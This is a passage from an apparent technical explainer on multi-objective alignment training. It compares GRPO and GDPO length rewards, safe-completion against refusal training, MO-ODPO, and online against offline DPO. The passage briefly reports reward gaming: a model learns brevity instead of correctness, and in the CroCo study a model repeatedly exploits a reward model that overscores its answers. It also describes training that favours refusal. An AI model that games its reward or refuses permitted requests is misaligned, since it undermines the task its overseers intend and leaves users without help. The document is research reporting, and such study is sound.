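| None | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7 | 12.3 |

Only the last version beat the original model's accuracy. On easier tests, the accuracy of GRPO and GDPO was much closer.

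Changing the weights had less effect. With the ordinary length reward, lowering its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 moved the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 points. A short answer is much easier to produce than a correct one, and the model learned to be brief almost regardless of the weight. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, lowering its weight steadily made answers longer.

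A similar rule for the medicine prompt could always reward harmlessness but reward helpfulness only when harmlessness is at least 0.8. The rewards would be 0 for A, 0.5 for E, 1 for B and 1.8 for C. Unlike the product, this reward produces a signal in a group of As and Bs, but the signal favours refusal. Until the model sampled a C, training would make it safer but perhaps no more likely to write one.

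### Teaching the answer before rewarding it

OpenAI's safe-completion training uses the product reward in reinforcement learning, but it first teaches the model to write the missing answers, those that score above zero on both factors. Yuan and colleagues gave a reasoning model each prompt with the relevant safety policy and instructed it to choose between a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. A second model filtered out unsafe results. The researchers then fine-tuned on the original prompts without the policy, so that the model learned to make this choice unaided.

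In the controlled comparison with refusal training, human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, an automatic grader rated the two models equally safe and scored the safe-completion model about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. The safe-completion model did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour.

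The differences were larger between the deployed models. Reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5's answers as safe, compared with 85% of o3's. Graders judged 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers on biological risk to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These two models differ in much more than safety training, so the controlled comparison is better evidence about the method.

### Online DPO with several objectives

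DPO can also use on-policy data and several rewards. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MO-ODPO, the method that gave Lee and colleagues only a narrow range of trade-offs. For each prompt, MO-ODPO draws new random reward weights, samples two answers, ranks them by weighted reward, and runs DPO on the pair.

On the medicine prompt, this ranking favours C over A and B at most weights, but the model still has to sample C first.

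Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO on Anthropic's conversations and on Reddit summaries, using two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model and roughly equal computation for each method. MO-ODPO's Pareto front dominated those of rewarded soups, Rewards-in-Context and reinforcement learning with weights in the prompt. It did not dominate the front produced by using online DPO to train a separate model on each objective and then averaging the models' weights. That approach scored higher on each objective alone but gave worse trade-offs between objectives. When another model judged the answers, MO-ODPO's win rate was 3 to 15 points higher than those of the other methods.

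Some answers recognisably satisfied both objectives. A user asked how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, MO-ODPO's model advised against it and explained the risks, while the model trained by reinforcement learning suggested a fake résumé.

The choice of training weights affected whether the model kept giving such answers. On Anthropic's conversations, drawing mostly extreme weights produced a model that gave either helpful or harmless answers and could not balance the two. This fits the medicine example, where C loses at both extremes, so the model gets little practice at giving it. On summaries, however, drawing mostly balanced weights made the model give similar answers whatever the user asked for.

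None of the alternatives was DPO on a fixed dataset, so these experiments don't show how much of MO-ODPO's success came from sampling on-policy.

### Online and offline training at equal cost

Kim and colleagues compared offline and on-policy DPO using one reward. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three passes of offline DPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 41.3%, and three rounds of on-policy DPO reached 45.4%. In a summarisation test, offline DPO stopped improving after its first pass and then got worse, while on-policy DPO made large gains over five rounds. The amount of training was the same, but on-policy DPO also needed new answers and scores every round. With the same budget, offline DPO could have used several times as many different pairs.

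*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) makes a fairer comparison in protein modelling by giving online and offline DPO the same number of calls to the program that scores a predicted structure. With 100 calls, the two methods scored almost the same. With 1,000, online DPO reached an average score of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. Extra scores helped little when they were all for the starting model's output. The comparison covers only one protein and one reward, and it doesn't equalise computing time.

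Part of the online advantage may come from the separate reward model. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also finds that repeated rounds of DPO consistently beat the offline version. It reports that a separately trained preference model classified newly generated answers more accurately than the DPO model's implied preferences did. A developer might therefore recover some of the gain without repeated sampling by training on the preference model's judgements.

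Sampling from the model during training can also give worse results. In *CroCo* (2026), which tunes models across languages, offline DPO improved on the baseline by about 0.6 within 200 steps, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of it. Both used the same outside reward model. *CroCo* attributes the failure to a feedback loop in which the model keeps finding answers that the reward model scores too highly, then learns from them. On the medicine prompt, a model in that loop would find D as easily as C.
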